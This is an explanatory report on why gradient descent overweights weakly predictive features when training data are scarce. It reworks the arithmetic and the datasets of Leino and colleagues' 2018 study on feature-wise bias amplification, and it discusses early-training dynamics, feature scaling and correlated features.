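# Why gradient descent overweights weakly predictive features when training data is scarce, and what this does to classifiers

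## What is a weak feature, and how does gradient descent weight it?

Gradient descent is the usual method for training classifiers, which are programs that sort cases into categories. It starts from a rough guess and adjusts the classifier's numerical settings in small steps, each meant to reduce the errors on a set of examples with known answers. When examples are few, the resulting settings can give too much weight to evidence that is only moderately informative. Leino, Black and colleagues (2018) described this effect in *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* and connected it to classifiers that predict one category too often.

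### Classifiers, features and weights

A binary classifier assigns each case to one of two classes. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* gives two everyday examples: a filter that separates spam from other email, and a model that judges from symptoms whether a patient has a disease. Take the disease. The label y is 1 for a patient who has it and 0 for one who does not. A feature is any quantity that the classifier takes as input, such as the level of some substance in the blood. A linear classifier multiplies each feature x by a number, its weight w, adds up the products, and then adds one more constant, the intercept:

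score = intercept + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

The classifier assigns a patient to class 1 if the score is positive and to class 0 if it is negative. A feature with a large positive weight counts strongly towards class 1 when its value is high. The intercept sets the threshold, so lowering it means every patient needs more evidence to be assigned to class 1.

Logistic regression is a linear classifier that also converts the score into a probability of class 1, using the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−score)). Suppose two blood readings have weights of 1 and 0.1, and the intercept is −0.55. A patient with readings of 1.2 and 3 has a score of 1.2 + 0.3 − 0.55 = 0.95, which gives a 72% probability of disease (own arithmetic). The last layer of a deep network usually does the same with features that the earlier layers compute, which is why Leino and colleagues could apply an analysis of linear classifiers to deep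 networks.

### How gradient descent sets the weights

During training, the logistic loss measures how wrong the classifier is. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigned to the correct label. If the patient above has the disease, the loss is about 0.3. If she is healthy, the classifier gave the correct label a probability of only 28%, so the loss is about 1.3. The loss is large for confident mistakes. For correct answers, it shrinks as confidence grows but never reaches zero.

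The gradient is a list of slopes, one per weight, showing how fast the total loss rises as that weight increases. Gradient descent moves every weight a little way against its slope, recomputes the slopes, and repeats. Mitchell (2017), in *Generative and Discriminative Classifiers*, a textbook chapter, works out the step for logistic regression, starting from weights of zero:

change in wⱼ = η × sum over the examples of (y − p) × xⱼ

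Here p is the predicted probability of class 1, so (y − p) is the prediction error, and η is a small constant, such as 0.01, that sets the step size. When all weights are zero, p is 0.5 for every patient. If the patient with readings of 1.2 and 3 has the disease, she adds 0.01 × 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.006 to the first weight and 0.01 × 0.5 × 3 = 0.015 to the second (own arithmetic). A healthy patient with the same readings would subtract the same amounts.

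This rule contains no variance term and no other direct measure of how reliable a reading is. The final weights can reflect reliability only through corrections accumulated over many steps and many patients.

Full-batch gradient descent sums the gradient over the whole training set before each step. Stochastic gradient descent, in the strict sense, takes a step after each example, so each step needs less computation but the path is noisier. Most practitioners use mini-batches as a compromise, which Google describes as containing between 10 and 1,000 examples.

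Training has converged when further steps hardly change the loss. The weights can still be poor, because they fit the patients in the training set, whose averages differ by chance from those of the wider population. Leino and colleagues also use "converge" to mean that the trained weights approach the best possible ones as the training set grows. The two meanings are easy to confuse, so anyone explaining the effect has to say whether training had too few steps or too few examples.

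Training data are linearly separable when some linear classifier puts every training example on the correct side. This is likely when there are many features and few examples. Doubling the weights and intercept of a classifier with no training errors changes none of its predictions, but it moves every probability closer to the correct label and so lowers the loss. An example with a score 2 on the correct side of zero has a loss of 0.127. Doubling the score to 4 reduces the loss to 0.018, and doubling it again to 8 reduces the loss to 0.0003 (own arithmetic). The loss therefore has no minimum at any finite weights.

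Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that the weights grow without limit while their direction, meaning their proportions to one another, approaches that of the maximum-margin classifier, the separating linear classifier furthest from the nearest training examples. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) presents this result as a standard example of a training method picking one solution among infinitely many that fit. The direction converges very slowly. For almost all datasets, the remaining distance shrinks in proportion to 1 / log(number of steps), so going from a thousand steps to a million only about halves it (own arithmetic).

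### The best possible weights

Judging whether a weight is too large requires knowing the right weight, which depends on a model of the data. Leino and colleagues used a standard model in which each case belongs to class 1 with a fixed probability, here one half. Within a class, each feature follows a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve. The feature's mean depends on the class, but its variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is the same in both classes. The features are also independent within each class, so among patients with the disease, a high first reading does not help predict the second.

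The Bayes-optimal classifier is the one with the lowest possible error on the distribution that generates the data. Bayes' rule gives it directly for this model. The odds of class 1 equal the prior odds multiplied, for each feature, by a ratio: how likely the observed value is in class 1, divided by how likely it is in class 0. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, in which feature j contributes

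[(xⱼ − μ₀ⱼ)² − (xⱼ − μ₁ⱼ)²] / 2σⱼ²

where μ₀ⱼ and μ₁ⱼ are its means in the two classes and σⱼ² is its variance. Multiply out the squares and the xⱼ² terms cancel, because both classes have the same variance. What remains is a constant plus a multiple of xⱼ, and the multiplier is the optimal weight:

wⱼ = (μ₁ⱼ − μ₀ⱼ) / σⱼ²

Each feature's weight is its mean in class 1 minus its mean in class 0, divided by its variance. Mitchell goes through the algebra line by line, but he reverses the sign of the score, so his weights have the opposite sign. The leftover constants add up to the intercept. If both blood readings have mean 0 in healthy patients and mean 1 in sick ones, with variances of 1 and 10, the formula gives the weights of 1 and 0.1 and the intercept of −0.55 from the earlier example.

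We divide by the variance rather than its square root, the standard deviation, because noise affects the weight twice. Measured in standard deviations, a noisy feature has a smaller gap between its class means, so it should get a smaller weight. Converting that weight back to the original units divides it by the standard deviation again.

A strong feature has a large weight in the Bayes-optimal classifier. A weak feature predicts the label better than chance but has only a small optimal weight, either because its variance is high or because its means for the two classes are close together. A classifier overweights a feature when it gives the feature more weight than the Bayes-optimal classifier does, measured either in absolute terms or relative to the other features. Suppose the optimal weights for a strong and a weak feature are 1 and 0.1. If training returns 10 and 1, both weights are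 ten times too large in absolute terms, but their ratio is correct, and if the intercept has grown by the same factor, every predicted label stays the same. If training returns 1 and 0.3, the weak feature has three times its proper weight relative to the strong one, and some predicted labels change. On separable data, the weights grow for as long as training runs, so their absolute size depends partly on when training stopped, and relative overweighting is more informative.

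Leino and colleagues note that, for this Gaussian model, logistic regression reaches the Bayes-optimal weights in the limit of unlimited data. Any overweighting must therefore come from limited training data.

### Weak alone, strong together

How much is a weak feature worth? For equally common classes, the proof that Leino and colleagues give for their first proposition implies that the Bayes-optimal classifier is right with probability Φ(D/2). Φ(z) is the probability that a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and variance 1 falls below z. D is the distance between the class means in units of standard deviations, which statisticians call the Mahalanobis distance. With independent features its square is a plain sum:

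D² = sum over the features of (μ₁ⱼ − μ₀ⱼ)² / σⱼ²

Suppose every feature has a mean difference of 1. One feature of variance 1 gives D = 1 and an accuracy of Φ(0.5), or 69%. One feature of variance 10 gives D² = 0.1, so D = 0.32 and the accuracy is Φ(0.16), or 56%, slightly better than chance. But each additional weak feature adds 0.1 to D², so 256 of them give D² = 25.6, D = 5.06 and an accuracy of Φ(2.53), or just over 99%. The table gives some intermediate values (all figures were calculated for this report).

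| Features in the classifier | Optimal weight of each | D | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 strong (variance 1) | 1 | 1.00 | 69% |
| 1 weak (variance 10) | 0.1 | 0.32 | 56% |
| 10 weak | 0.1 | 1.00 | 69% |
| 100 weak | 0.1 | 3.16 | 94% |
| 256 weak | 0.1 | 5.06 | 99% |

In this example, ten weak features together predict as well as one strong feature, and 256 predict far better than any single strong one. The numbers come from synthetic experiments by Leino and colleagues, who set the variance of the weak features to 10 in one series and used 256 features in another.

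*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives a more extreme example. One feature agrees with the label, say, 95% of the time. The others are Gaussian, with variance 1 and means slightly above or below zero depending on the class. With 10,000 such features, means of ±0.03 are enough for their average to classify more than 99% of cases correctly, although each alone is right about 51% of the time (own arithmetic from the paper's condition). The paper is about security, because an adversary who shifts every weak feature a little can overturn the average. But the example also shows why a classifier built for ordinary accuracy should rely on weak features, even when a much better single feature is available. Reliance on weak features is therefore not in itself evidence of a fault, though a classifier may rely on them too much.

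Leino and colleagues call the division into strong and weak features somewhat artificial, since real features seldom fall into two clear groups. Weights also depend on units. Recording a reading in milligrams instead of grams divides its optimal weight by a thousand but leaves it exactly as informative. Even without a change of units, two features with the same optimal weight can differ in how well they predict the class. A feature with variance 1 and a mean difference of 0.1 has an optimal weight of 0.1, like the weak feature in the table, but on its own it is right only 52% of the time, compared with 56% for the weak feature (own arithmetic). Comparing features by weight works best when they share a scale, as they do when every mean difference is 1.

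### Three meanings of "bias"

The literature on this effect uses the word "bias" for three different things. One is the intercept, which programmers often call the bias term. Google warns readers not to confuse it with bias in the sense of unfairness, and calling it the intercept avoids the problem.

Inductive bias is what makes a learning method prefer one solution over others that fit the training data equally well. Every method needs one, because a finite set of examples doesn't determine what to predict for new cases. For example, infinitely many classifiers fit separable data without error, and the logistic loss has no explicit margin term, yet Soudry and colleagues showed that gradient descent approaches the classifier with the largest margin. Other training methods can approach a different classifier. Soudry and colleagues give the example of Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent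 that adapts its step size for each weight.

Bias amplification is a property of a trained classifier's predictions. Leino and colleagues define it as the expected value of prediction minus label:

bias amplification = E[h(x) − y]

where h(x) is the predicted class, 0 or 1, and E stands for the average over the distribution that generates the data. This equals the rate at which the classifier predicts class 1 minus the true rate of class 1. If 500 of 1,000 patients have the disease and the classifier flags 620, the value is 0.12. Zero does not mean accurate, since errors in the two directions cancel, and a coin toss scores zero when the classes are equal. A single classifier can also score above or below zero because of an unlucky training set. Leino and colleagues therefore speak of systematic bias only when the average over many training sets differs from zero.

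*When majority rules, minority loses* (Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues, 2025) uses "bias amplification" differently, to mean that training tends to fit a majority group in the data first and a minority group late.

Bias caused by training is easiest to isolate when the classes are equally common, because the Bayes-optimal classifier then has exactly zero bias amplification in the Gaussian model. Any systematic bias must therefore come from a difference between the trained classifier and the optimal one. When one class is more common and the features are poor, the optimal classifier itself overpredicts the common class. With three quarters of cases in class 1 and D = 1/2, for example, it predicts class 1 almost every time, and any correction would reduce accuracy.

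Leino and colleagues claim that gradient descent has an inductive bias towards overweighting weak features when training data are scarce. They also claim that when more of these features point towards one class than the other, the classifier predicts that class too often, even if both classes are equally common.

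## What did the study that reported the effect find?

Researchers knew before 2018 that classifiers can exaggerate patterns in their training data. In an image-labelling study by Zhao and colleagues (2017), which Leino and colleagues cite, women were twice as likely as men to be the person cooking in the data, and five times as likely in the model's predictions. Researchers usually attributed over-prediction to class imbalance, since a classifier that minimises its total errors makes few extra errors by neglecting a rare class. Leino and colleagues wanted to show that over-prediction also occurs when the classes are equally common. To do so, they had to separate the over-prediction that even the best possible classifier shows from any that training adds.

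### Over-prediction by the best classifier

Their first proposition gives the bias amplification of the Bayes-optimal classifier for the Gaussian model. Write p for the share of class 1 and D for the distance between the class means. Then

B = 1 − p − (1 − p) Φ(β + D/2) − p Φ(β − D/2), where β = −log(p / (1 − p)) / D

Within each class, the score is a weighted sum of independent Gaussian variables, so it is also Gaussian. With the optimal weights, its standard deviation is D in both classes, and the class means are D standard deviations apart. If the classes are equally common, the threshold is halfway between the means. If class 1 is more common, the optimal intercept is higher by log(p / (1 − p)), which moves the threshold towards class 0. β is the size of that shift in standard deviations. The two Φ terms are the fractions of class 0 and class 1 that still fall below the threshold, and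 the classifier assigns the rest to class 1.

Suppose p = 3/4 and D = 1/2. Then β = −1.099 / 0.5 = −2.197. Only Φ(−1.947) = 2.6% of class 0 and Φ(−2.447) = 0.7% of class 1 fall below the threshold, or 1.2% of all cases. The classifier predicts class 1 for the other 98.8%, so B = 0.238 (own arithmetic). Its accuracy is 75.1%, barely better than the 75% from always predicting class 1. Moving the threshold until class 1 makes up three quarters of the predictions would remove the over-prediction but cut accuracy to about 69%. This is why Leino and colleagues call this component unavoidable. The features are so poor that the class share is better evidence of a case's class.

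B shrinks quickly as the features improve. At the same class share, it is 0.14 for D = 1 and 0.04 for D = 2 (own arithmetic). Leino and colleagues compared the formula with measurements on four public datasets, using Gaussian naive Bayes, which estimates the mean and variance of each feature in each class and applies Bayes' rule. They picked datasets where the features were roughly independent within each class and this method beat logistic regression. The table compares their measurements with the formula's values for the same p and D (own arithmetic).

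| Dataset | Share of class 1 | D | B from the formula | B measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banknote | 0.56 | 1.87 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Breast cancer | 0.63 | 1.81 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Pima diabetes | 0.66 | 1.15 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Drug consumption | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.16 | 0.12 |

The predicted and measured values agree roughly, in that the two datasets with the largest predicted values also have the largest measured ones. The Gaussian model is only an approximation. For the breast cancer data, it implies an accuracy of about 83%, but the classifier reached 94.2%.

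When p = 1/2, β is zero, the Φ terms add up to one half, and B is zero for any D. The synthetic experiments rely on this.

### The synthetic experiments

Leino and colleagues suspected an imbalance among the features. They define a feature's orientation as the sign of its mean in class 1 minus its mean in class 0, so a feature with a positive sign points towards class 1. The data show feature asymmetry towards a class when more features point towards it than towards the other. They give the hypothetical example of a classifier that predicts gender from photographs of faces. Long hair, eyeliner, purses, smiles and necklaces might each be slightly more common among women, while a few stronger clues, such as a necktie or a moustache, point towards men. If training gives the weak clues too much weight, the larger group of them makes the classifier predict "woman" too often.

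The synthetic data have this structure in an extreme form. The classes are equally common. The two strong features have variance 1, and they balance because one has a higher mean in class 1 and the other has a higher mean in class 0. The weak features all have mean 0 in class 0, mean 1 in class 1 and a larger variance. (In the paper, σ denotes these variances, although it usually denotes a standard deviation.) Leino and colleagues trained logistic regression by stochastic gradient descent on 100, 500 or 1,000 examples and averaged the results over 100 training runs.

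With 256 weak features of variance 10, D² = 2 + 25.6 = 27.6, so the best classifier for such data is 99.6% accurate and predicts class 1 exactly half the time. A trained classifier that predicts class 1 for 70% of cases must be wrong on at least 20% of all cases (own arithmetic). Skew, a shorter name for bias amplification, therefore lowers accuracy here without any benefit.

In one series, the variance of the weak features stayed at 10 and their number rose to about 400. The rate of class-1 predictions rose with the number of weak features, but it rose less when there were more training examples. In another series, the number of weak features stayed at 256 and the variance changed. When the variance was close to that of the strong features, there was little skew, even though 257 of the 258 features pointed towards class 1, so the skew required weak features as well as asymmetry. With more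 training examples, a skew appeared only at higher variances. At very high variances the effect eased again, because the classifier reduced the contribution of such noisy features. This is why the abstract uses the term "moderately-predictive" features and doesn't just call them poor.

Leino and colleagues also measured how far the trained weights of weak features exceeded their optimal values, which are 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5 for features of variance 3, 4 and 5. The excess was larger for the noisier features and shrank as the training set grew towards 1,000 examples. They concluded that gradient descent tends to overuse weak features before it converges, and they separately compared training methods to support attributing the overuse to gradient descent.

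### Two gaps in the measurements

The excess is the trained weight minus the optimal weight, so general growth of all the weights would also produce one. Multiplying every weight and the intercept of the optimal classifier by 30 would turn a weak weight of 1/3 into 10, an excess of 9.7, without changing the proportions between weights (own arithmetic). Such growth is likely in small samples. A linear classifier with 258 features and an intercept can fit any labels on 100 examples, barring exact coincidences, so these data are separable. Leino and colleagues plotted the excess on a scale that runs to 15, some 45 times the largest optimal weight, so growth in overall size probably contributed to it.

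The order of the excesses suggests that uniform weight growth does not fully explain the effect. If all weights grew by the same factor in every experiment, the excess would be smallest for the noisiest features, because their optimal weights are smallest. For example, a factor of 30 gives an excess of 9.7 at variance 3 but only 5.8 at variance 5. Leino and colleagues observed the opposite order. Uniform growth could still explain this, but only if the factor rose steeply with the variance.

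The skew is better evidence of distorted proportions, since uniform growth cannot cause it. But it could come from either weak weights that are too large relative to the strong ones or an intercept that does not match the weights. Leino and colleagues published neither the strong weights nor the intercepts, so their claim of relative overweighting is an inference. A plot of the ratio of weak to strong weights would have tested it directly.

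Leino and colleagues also don't report how many passes over the data they made for any of the logistic regressions. For the real datasets, they used SGDClassifier from the Python library scikit-learn. Before version 0.21, this program made five passes by default, according to its reference page, *sklearn.linear_model.SGDClassifier*. By default, version 0.19 also applied a small penalty on squared weights and set no tolerance at which training would stop. It is unknown whether Leino and colleagues kept these settings.

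If the synthetic experiments used a fixed number of passes, models given more examples also trained for more updates, so the improvement with more data could come partly from the additional updates. At one update per example, for instance, five passes amount to 500 updates with 100 examples and 5,000 with 1,000 (own arithmetic). The published curves do not show how much of the improvement comes from more data and how much from more updates.

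### Seven real datasets

Leino and colleagues then trained logistic regression on seven real datasets, which they chose for their many features and two-class labels. They averaged the results over 20 training runs. The table lists the values before any remedy was tried, in order of skew. They also ran these experiments on a synthetic dataset and two image networks.

| Dataset | Features | Examples | Class 1 (%) | Features pointing to class 1 (%) | Skew (points) | Accuracy (%) |
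|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| smokers | 19,993 | 187 | 51.9 | 50.4 | 47.4 | 50.0 |
| prostate | 5,966 | 102 | 51.0 | 44.4 | 47.3 | 52.7 |
| colon | 2,000 | 62 | 64.5 | 51.0 | 23.1 | 58.5 |
| glioma | 22,283 | 85 | 69.4 | 54.8 | 17.4 | 76.3 |
| arcene | 10,000 | 200 | 56.0 | 57.7 | 2.7 | 68.9 |
| pc/mac | 1,943 | 3,289 | 50.5 | 60.6 | 1.6 | 89.0 |
| micromass | 1,300 | 571 | 69.0 | 54.1 | 0.68 | 98.4 |

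The two figures for the size of pc/mac may be swapped in the paper, but either way it has by far the most examples. For prostate, the paper's text gives an original accuracy of 57.7%, while its table gives 52.7%. The figure in the text must be a mistake, because a skew of 47.3 points requires an error rate of at least 47.3%, which means an accuracy of at most 52.7%.

On the smokers and prostate datasets, the classifiers predicted the same class for nearly every case. If the skew was towards class 1, they predicted that class for 99.3% of cases in smokers and 98.3% in prostate (own calculation). On smokers and colon, they were less accurate than a rule that always predicts the more common class, which would be right for 51.9% of cases in smokers and 64.5% in colon.

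Not all of this skew comes from training. The classes in glioma are unequal, and under the Gaussian model a Bayes-optimal classifier with the same class share and 76% accuracy would already over-predict the larger class by about 10 points (own arithmetic). In prostate, the classes are nearly equal, and removing weak features raised accuracy to 90.2%. A Bayes-optimal classifier with that accuracy and class share would have a skew of about a tenth of a point. In smokers, accuracy after removing weak features was 59.0%, and the Bayes-optimal skew would be about 5 points. Most of the skew in prostate and smokers was therefore avoidable.

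### Does asymmetry explain the skew on real data?

Two datasets in the table seem to conflict with the proposed explanation. Pc/mac has the strongest asymmetry towards class 1 but almost no skew. Prostate has an extreme skew, although most of its features point towards class 0. Whether prostate contradicts the explanation depends on the direction of its skew.

Bias amplification is defined as a signed quantity, and the table uses the same symbol, but every value in it is positive. The figures for the smokers data cast some doubt on whether the table kept the signs. The error rate is the share of all cases wrongly put in class 1 plus the share wrongly put in class 0, and a signed skew is the first share minus the second. With an error rate of 50.0% and a skew of 47.4 points, 48.7% of all cases would have to be wrongly put in class 1. Only class 0 cases can be misclassified that way, and they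 make up just 48.1% of the total (own arithmetic).

The discrepancy is small, and a test set with slightly different class shares would remove it. It would also disappear if the table averages absolute values and some runs predicted class 1 for nearly everyone while others predicted class 0. The published accuracy of 50.0% fits this second explanation slightly better, because an even mixture of the two kinds of run would average 50.0%, whereas always predicting class 1 would be right 51.9% of the time.

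Under the signed reading, the prostate dataset contradicts the asymmetry account. Under the absolute reading, it may support the account, since the classifier could have favoured class 0, towards which 55.6% of the features point. Skew and error rate are equal in this dataset, so nearly all the errors within each run fell on one side. The table doesn't show which side, so the dataset cannot settle the question.

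If the reported average is of absolute skews, the claim that the skews are systematic is also weaker. A classifier that strongly favors one class in half the runs and the other class in the rest has an average signed skew near zero but a large average absolute skew. It is also unclear from the paper whether the 20 runs used different training sets or one random split of the data trained on 20 times.

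Other rows are informative whichever reading is right. The low skew of pc/mac fits the account, which requires scarce data as well as asymmetry, because pc/mac has thousands of examples. Smokers is harder to explain. Its features are almost perfectly balanced, with a surplus of about 160 out of nearly 20,000 pointing towards class 1, yet its skew is the largest in the table. Arcene presents the opposite problem, with a surplus of about 1,540 features and only 200 examples, but a skew of just 2.7 points (own arithmetic). Leino and colleagues could fairly reply that the count treats all features alike, and that a modest surplus of influential features matters more than a large surplus of useless ones. But that also makes the published percentages a poor test of their explanation.

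Across the seven datasets, the rank correlation between skew and the share of features pointing to class 1 is −0.75, whereas the asymmetry account implies a positive value. Using the distance of that share from 50% instead gives a correlation of −0.5. The number of features per example, which measures how scarce the data is, has a correlation of +0.68 with skew (own arithmetic). With seven datasets, none of these correlations is statistically significant, but data scarcity looks like a better predictor of the skew than asymmetry.

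The skew on smokers and prostate could also come from the scale of the features, since Leino and colleagues do not report putting them on a common scale. In gradient descent, each example changes a weight in proportion to the feature's value, so with large positive values a single example can shift the scores of nearly all cases in the same direction. After a short training run, the last few examples might then determine which class almost every case is assigned to. This would produce near-constant predictions without any asymmetry, and their direction could vary from run to run. This is a conjecture, but it would be easy to test by standardising the features, training for longer and checking whether the skew remains.

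### Later work

No one appears to have published an independent replication of these experiments. The closest later evidence comes from Lee, Baruzzo and colleagues (2024), in *Validity of Feature Importance in Low-Performing Machine Learning for Tabular Biomedical Data*. They relate their results to the 2018 claim, but they used random forests, which combine many decision trees and don't use gradient descent.

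Lee and colleagues created synthetic data with 20 independent features. The label depended on whether a weighted sum of the features passed a threshold, and the weights rose in equal steps from the first feature to the twentieth. They then degraded the classifier in two ways, either by repeatedly cutting the number of examples roughly in half or by removing features, starting with the most important. With only 10 examples, the features' importance scores overlapped too much to show a clear order. With all the examples but only 10 features, the order stayed clear, even though the classifier performed slightly worse than the one trained on 10 examples. Lee and colleagues conclude that scarce data can make the gap between important and unimportant features look too small. When they repeated the comparison on six real biomedical datasets, only two showed a statistically significant difference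 between the methods of degradation, and those two differed in opposite directions.

Lee and colleagues also offer an explanation that would apply to any learning method. To discover that one yes-or-no feature matters more than another, a classifier needs examples in which swapping the two values would change the label. At least one must have the first feature without the second, and at least one must have the second without the first. Among d examples close enough to the threshold, the probability of having both kinds is 1 − 2(3/4)^d + (1/2)^d. That is 12.5% for two such examples, 56% for five and 89% for ten (calculated here from their formula). Small training sets therefore often lack the information needed to tell strong features from weak ones. Part of the flattening may also come from the measure, since the importance scores they used cannot fall below zero, so chance can only raise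 a useless feature's score.

This supports the link between scarce data and poorly separated features, but not the claim about gradient descent. Lee and colleagues also did not measure whether their forests over-predicted a class. Recent theory on "bias amplification" mostly concerns groups in the data. Bachoc and colleagues derive a lower bound on the extra training needed to move beyond a predictor that mainly reflects the majority group. *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (2025) analyses differences in test performance between social groups for ridge regression, a linear method that penalises large weights. Neither abstract describes a test of whether gradient descent overweights weak features when the classes are equally common.

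## Why do weak features get too much weight early in training?

The first step of gradient descent changes each feature's weight according to the distance between its class means, regardless of its variance. A noisy feature therefore initially gets as much weight as a reliable one whose class means are equally far apart. Later steps correct this but can do so slowly. The initial error occurs even with unlimited data.

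### The first step

With all weights at zero, the prediction error y − p is +½ for each sick patient and −½ for each healthy one. Putting these errors into the update rule, with n patients of whom half are sick, gives

first change in wⱼ = (ηn / 4) × (mean of xⱼ in the sick − mean of xⱼ in the healthy)

The Bayes-optimal weight is the same difference of means divided by the variance. The first step leaves out the division.

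For the two blood readings with a mean difference of 1 and variances of 1 and 10, both weights move to 0.25 with 100 patients and η = 0.01, apart from chance differences between the sample and true means. The weak and strong features now have equal weights, although the weak feature's optimal weight is a tenth of the strong feature's (own arithmetic).

With equal weights and the best possible threshold, the classifier is right for 62% of patients. The optimal weights give 70%, and the strong reading alone gives 69%, so at this point including the weak reading lowers accuracy. Equal weights reduce accuracy much less when weak features carry most of the information. In the synthetic data of Leino and colleagues, with 256 weak features of variance 10 and two strong ones, weights of equal size would give 99.5% accuracy, against an optimum of 99.6% (own arithmetic). The large skews they measured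 must therefore have some cause besides wrongly proportioned weights, such as a misplaced threshold or chance errors in a small sample.

### How the weights approach their final values

The later steps are easiest to follow for the squared loss, which is half the squared difference between the score and a numerical label. Subtract the averages from the features and the label, so that the intercept drops out, and suppose that the features are uncorrelated. Let c be a feature's covariance with the label, which measures how strongly the two vary together, and let v be the feature's variance. The slope of the average loss with respect to the weight w is vw − c. If the steps are very small, the weight changes at the rate

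dw/dt = c − vw

where t is the step size multiplied by the number of steps. Starting from zero, the solution is

w(t) = (c / v) × (1 − e^(−vt))

At the start of training, a feature's weight w grows at rate c, whatever the feature's variance v. The term −vw slows this growth only once the weight has grown, and does so sooner for a noisy feature. The weight eventually settles at c/v, whereas the first step is proportional to c alone.

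The table follows two features with c = 1 and variances of 1 and 10 (own arithmetic).

| Training time t | Strong weight (v = 1) | Weak weight (v = 10) | Weak / strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.96 |
| 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.063 | 0.66 |
| 0.3 | 0.259 | 0.095 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0.632 | 0.100 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.100 | 0.10 |

The weak weight reaches 95% of its final value at t = 0.3, and the strong weight at t = 3. Between those times, the classifier relies too heavily on the weak feature because the strong feature's weight is still too small.

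*A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (2018) derives the same factor, 1 − e^(−ts), for a direction of variance s, and shows that stopping early shrinks low-variance directions most. A direction here is a weighted combination of features that is uncorrelated with the other combinations. When features are correlated, the factor applies to these combinations rather than to each feature separately. *Random Matrix Theory of Early-Stopped Gradient Flow* (2026) gives the solution for any starting weights. The influence of the starting weights fades at the same rates, so it lasts longest in low-variance directions.

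The logistic loss behaves similarly at first. For small scores, the predicted probability is close to ½ + score/4, which is accurate to within 0.02 for scores between −1 and 1. Substituting this into the update rule replaces v with v/4 in the equation above, so the ratio of the weights passes through the same values but takes four times as long to reach each one (own derivation). Once the scores are large, the approximation fails and the correction can take far longer.

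Early training favours features that vary a lot, so it overweights weak features only when their weakness comes from high variance. The weak features in the synthetic data of Leino and colleagues are weak for this reason. A feature can also be weak because its class means are close together. If such a feature has a variance of 1 and a mean difference a tenth of the strong feature's, then c = 0.1 and v = 1, and its weight is exactly a tenth of the strong feature's throughout training, which is the correct proportion.

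### Why this does not explain weights that are too large outright

In the table, the weak weight never exceeds its final value of 0.1, so the overweighting is only relative. The absolute excess that Leino and colleagues plotted must have another cause.

Their Gaussian model slightly violates the assumption that features are uncorrelated. Features that are independent within each class are still correlated across the whole dataset, because they all depend on the class. With one strong and one weak feature, this correlation makes the weak feature's weight rise about 15% above its final value before it settles (own arithmetic), which is far too little to explain excesses as large as those they plotted.

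Large steps are a more plausible explanation. With a step size η, the first step takes the weight to ηc, which overshoots the target c/v if η is greater than 1/v. The weight on the weak reading, with v = 10, overshoots at any step size above 0.1, while the strong weight does so only above 1. With the squared loss, a step size above 2/v makes a weight swing ever more widely around its target. The logistic loss prevents this runaway growth because a prediction error can never exceed 1, but large steps can still produce large weights.

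Weak features may get too much weight because the first training steps are too large. Leino and colleagues trained on the real datasets with scikit-learn's SGDClassifier. By default, it chooses its first step sizes by a rule that assumes examples have a length (the square root of the sum of the squared feature values) of about 1, according to *Stochastic Gradient Descent* in the library's user guide. In the synthetic data with 256 weak features of variance 10, a typical example has a length of about 52 (own arithmetic). If Leino and colleagues used the same program and default schedule there, the first updates were about fifty times longer than the rule is meant to produce. Each update also moves a weight in proportion to the feature's value in a single example, and noisier features have more extreme values. This would fit the published excesses, which were largest for the noisiest features,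 but it is a conjecture because the paper does not give the step sizes. Another possible cause is the growth of the weights on separable data, which depends on how few examples there are.

### Feature scaling

Since the early error comes from differences in variance, dividing each feature by its standard deviation within a class should remove it. The strong reading keeps its mean difference of 1, and the weak reading's falls to 1/√10 ≈ 0.32. Both then have variance 1, so the optimal weights equal the mean differences, and the first training step already moves the weights in those proportions. In the Gaussian model with independent features, centred data and unlimited examples, the weights keep those proportions throughout training (own derivation).

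In practice, most people divide by the standard deviation over the whole dataset, which is slightly larger than the within-class standard deviation because it includes the distance between the classes. The variances for the two readings are then 1.25 and 10.25. After the first step, the weak-to-strong weight ratio in the original units is 0.12, compared with an optimum of 0.10 (own arithmetic), so scaling reduces the error from a factor of ten to about 20%.

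Without scaling, the choice of units can decide which features dominate. Recording a reading in milligrams instead of grams adds no information, but it makes both the mean difference and the first weight a thousand times larger. Because that weight multiplies values that are also a thousand times larger, the reading's contribution to the score grows a millionfold.

According to the scikit-learn user guide, stochastic gradient descent is sensitive to feature scaling, so scaling the data is strongly recommended, for example to mean 0 and variance 1. The default step sizes in scikit-learn's SGDClassifier also work best on such data, according to its reference page. If Leino and colleagues did not scale their real datasets, some of the overweighting there could come from the lack of scaling.

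According to the guide, features with an intrinsic scale, such as word frequencies or yes-or-no indicators, don't need scaling. But early overweighting can occur with these features too. Suppose one word appears in 60% of the documents in class 1 and 50% of those in class 0, while a rarer word appears in 5% and 1%. The first step gives the common word 2.5 times the weight of the rare one, because the differences between the class means are 0.10 and 0.04. If the words occur independently within each class, the best weights for the squared loss give the common word 0.29 times the weight of the rare one (own arithmetic). The rare word has the lower variance, so its weight grows late.

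### Correlated weak features

Scaling treats each feature separately, so it cannot correct for features that repeat one another. Suppose a dataset contains the strong reading and ten exact copies of the weak one, all scaled to variance 1. Ten independent weak readings would together be as informative as the strong one, but ten copies are no more informative than one. The first step treats both cases the same way because it uses only each feature's mean difference. Each copy gets the weight appropriate for a single weak reading, so together they get ten times too much. The resulting classifier is right for 62% of patients, exactly as it would be with one weak reading and no scaling (own arithmetic).

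The ten copies also behave like the unscaled weak feature in the table later in training, because their sum divided by √10 has variance 10 and a mean difference of 1.

Real features are seldom exact copies of each other, but even weak correlations can have a large effect when there are many features. If k scaled features have the same mean difference and every pair has a correlation of ρ within each class, the optimal weight of each is smaller than for independent features by a factor of 1 + (k − 1)ρ. For 256 features with a correlation of only 0.1, that factor is 26.5 (own arithmetic). The first gradient descent step doesn't account for these correlations, so each of these features starts with 26.5 times its proper weight relative to an uncorrelated strong feature. Several datasets in the 2018 study consist of gene measurements, which are often correlated, so scaling might help less there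 than in the synthetic data.

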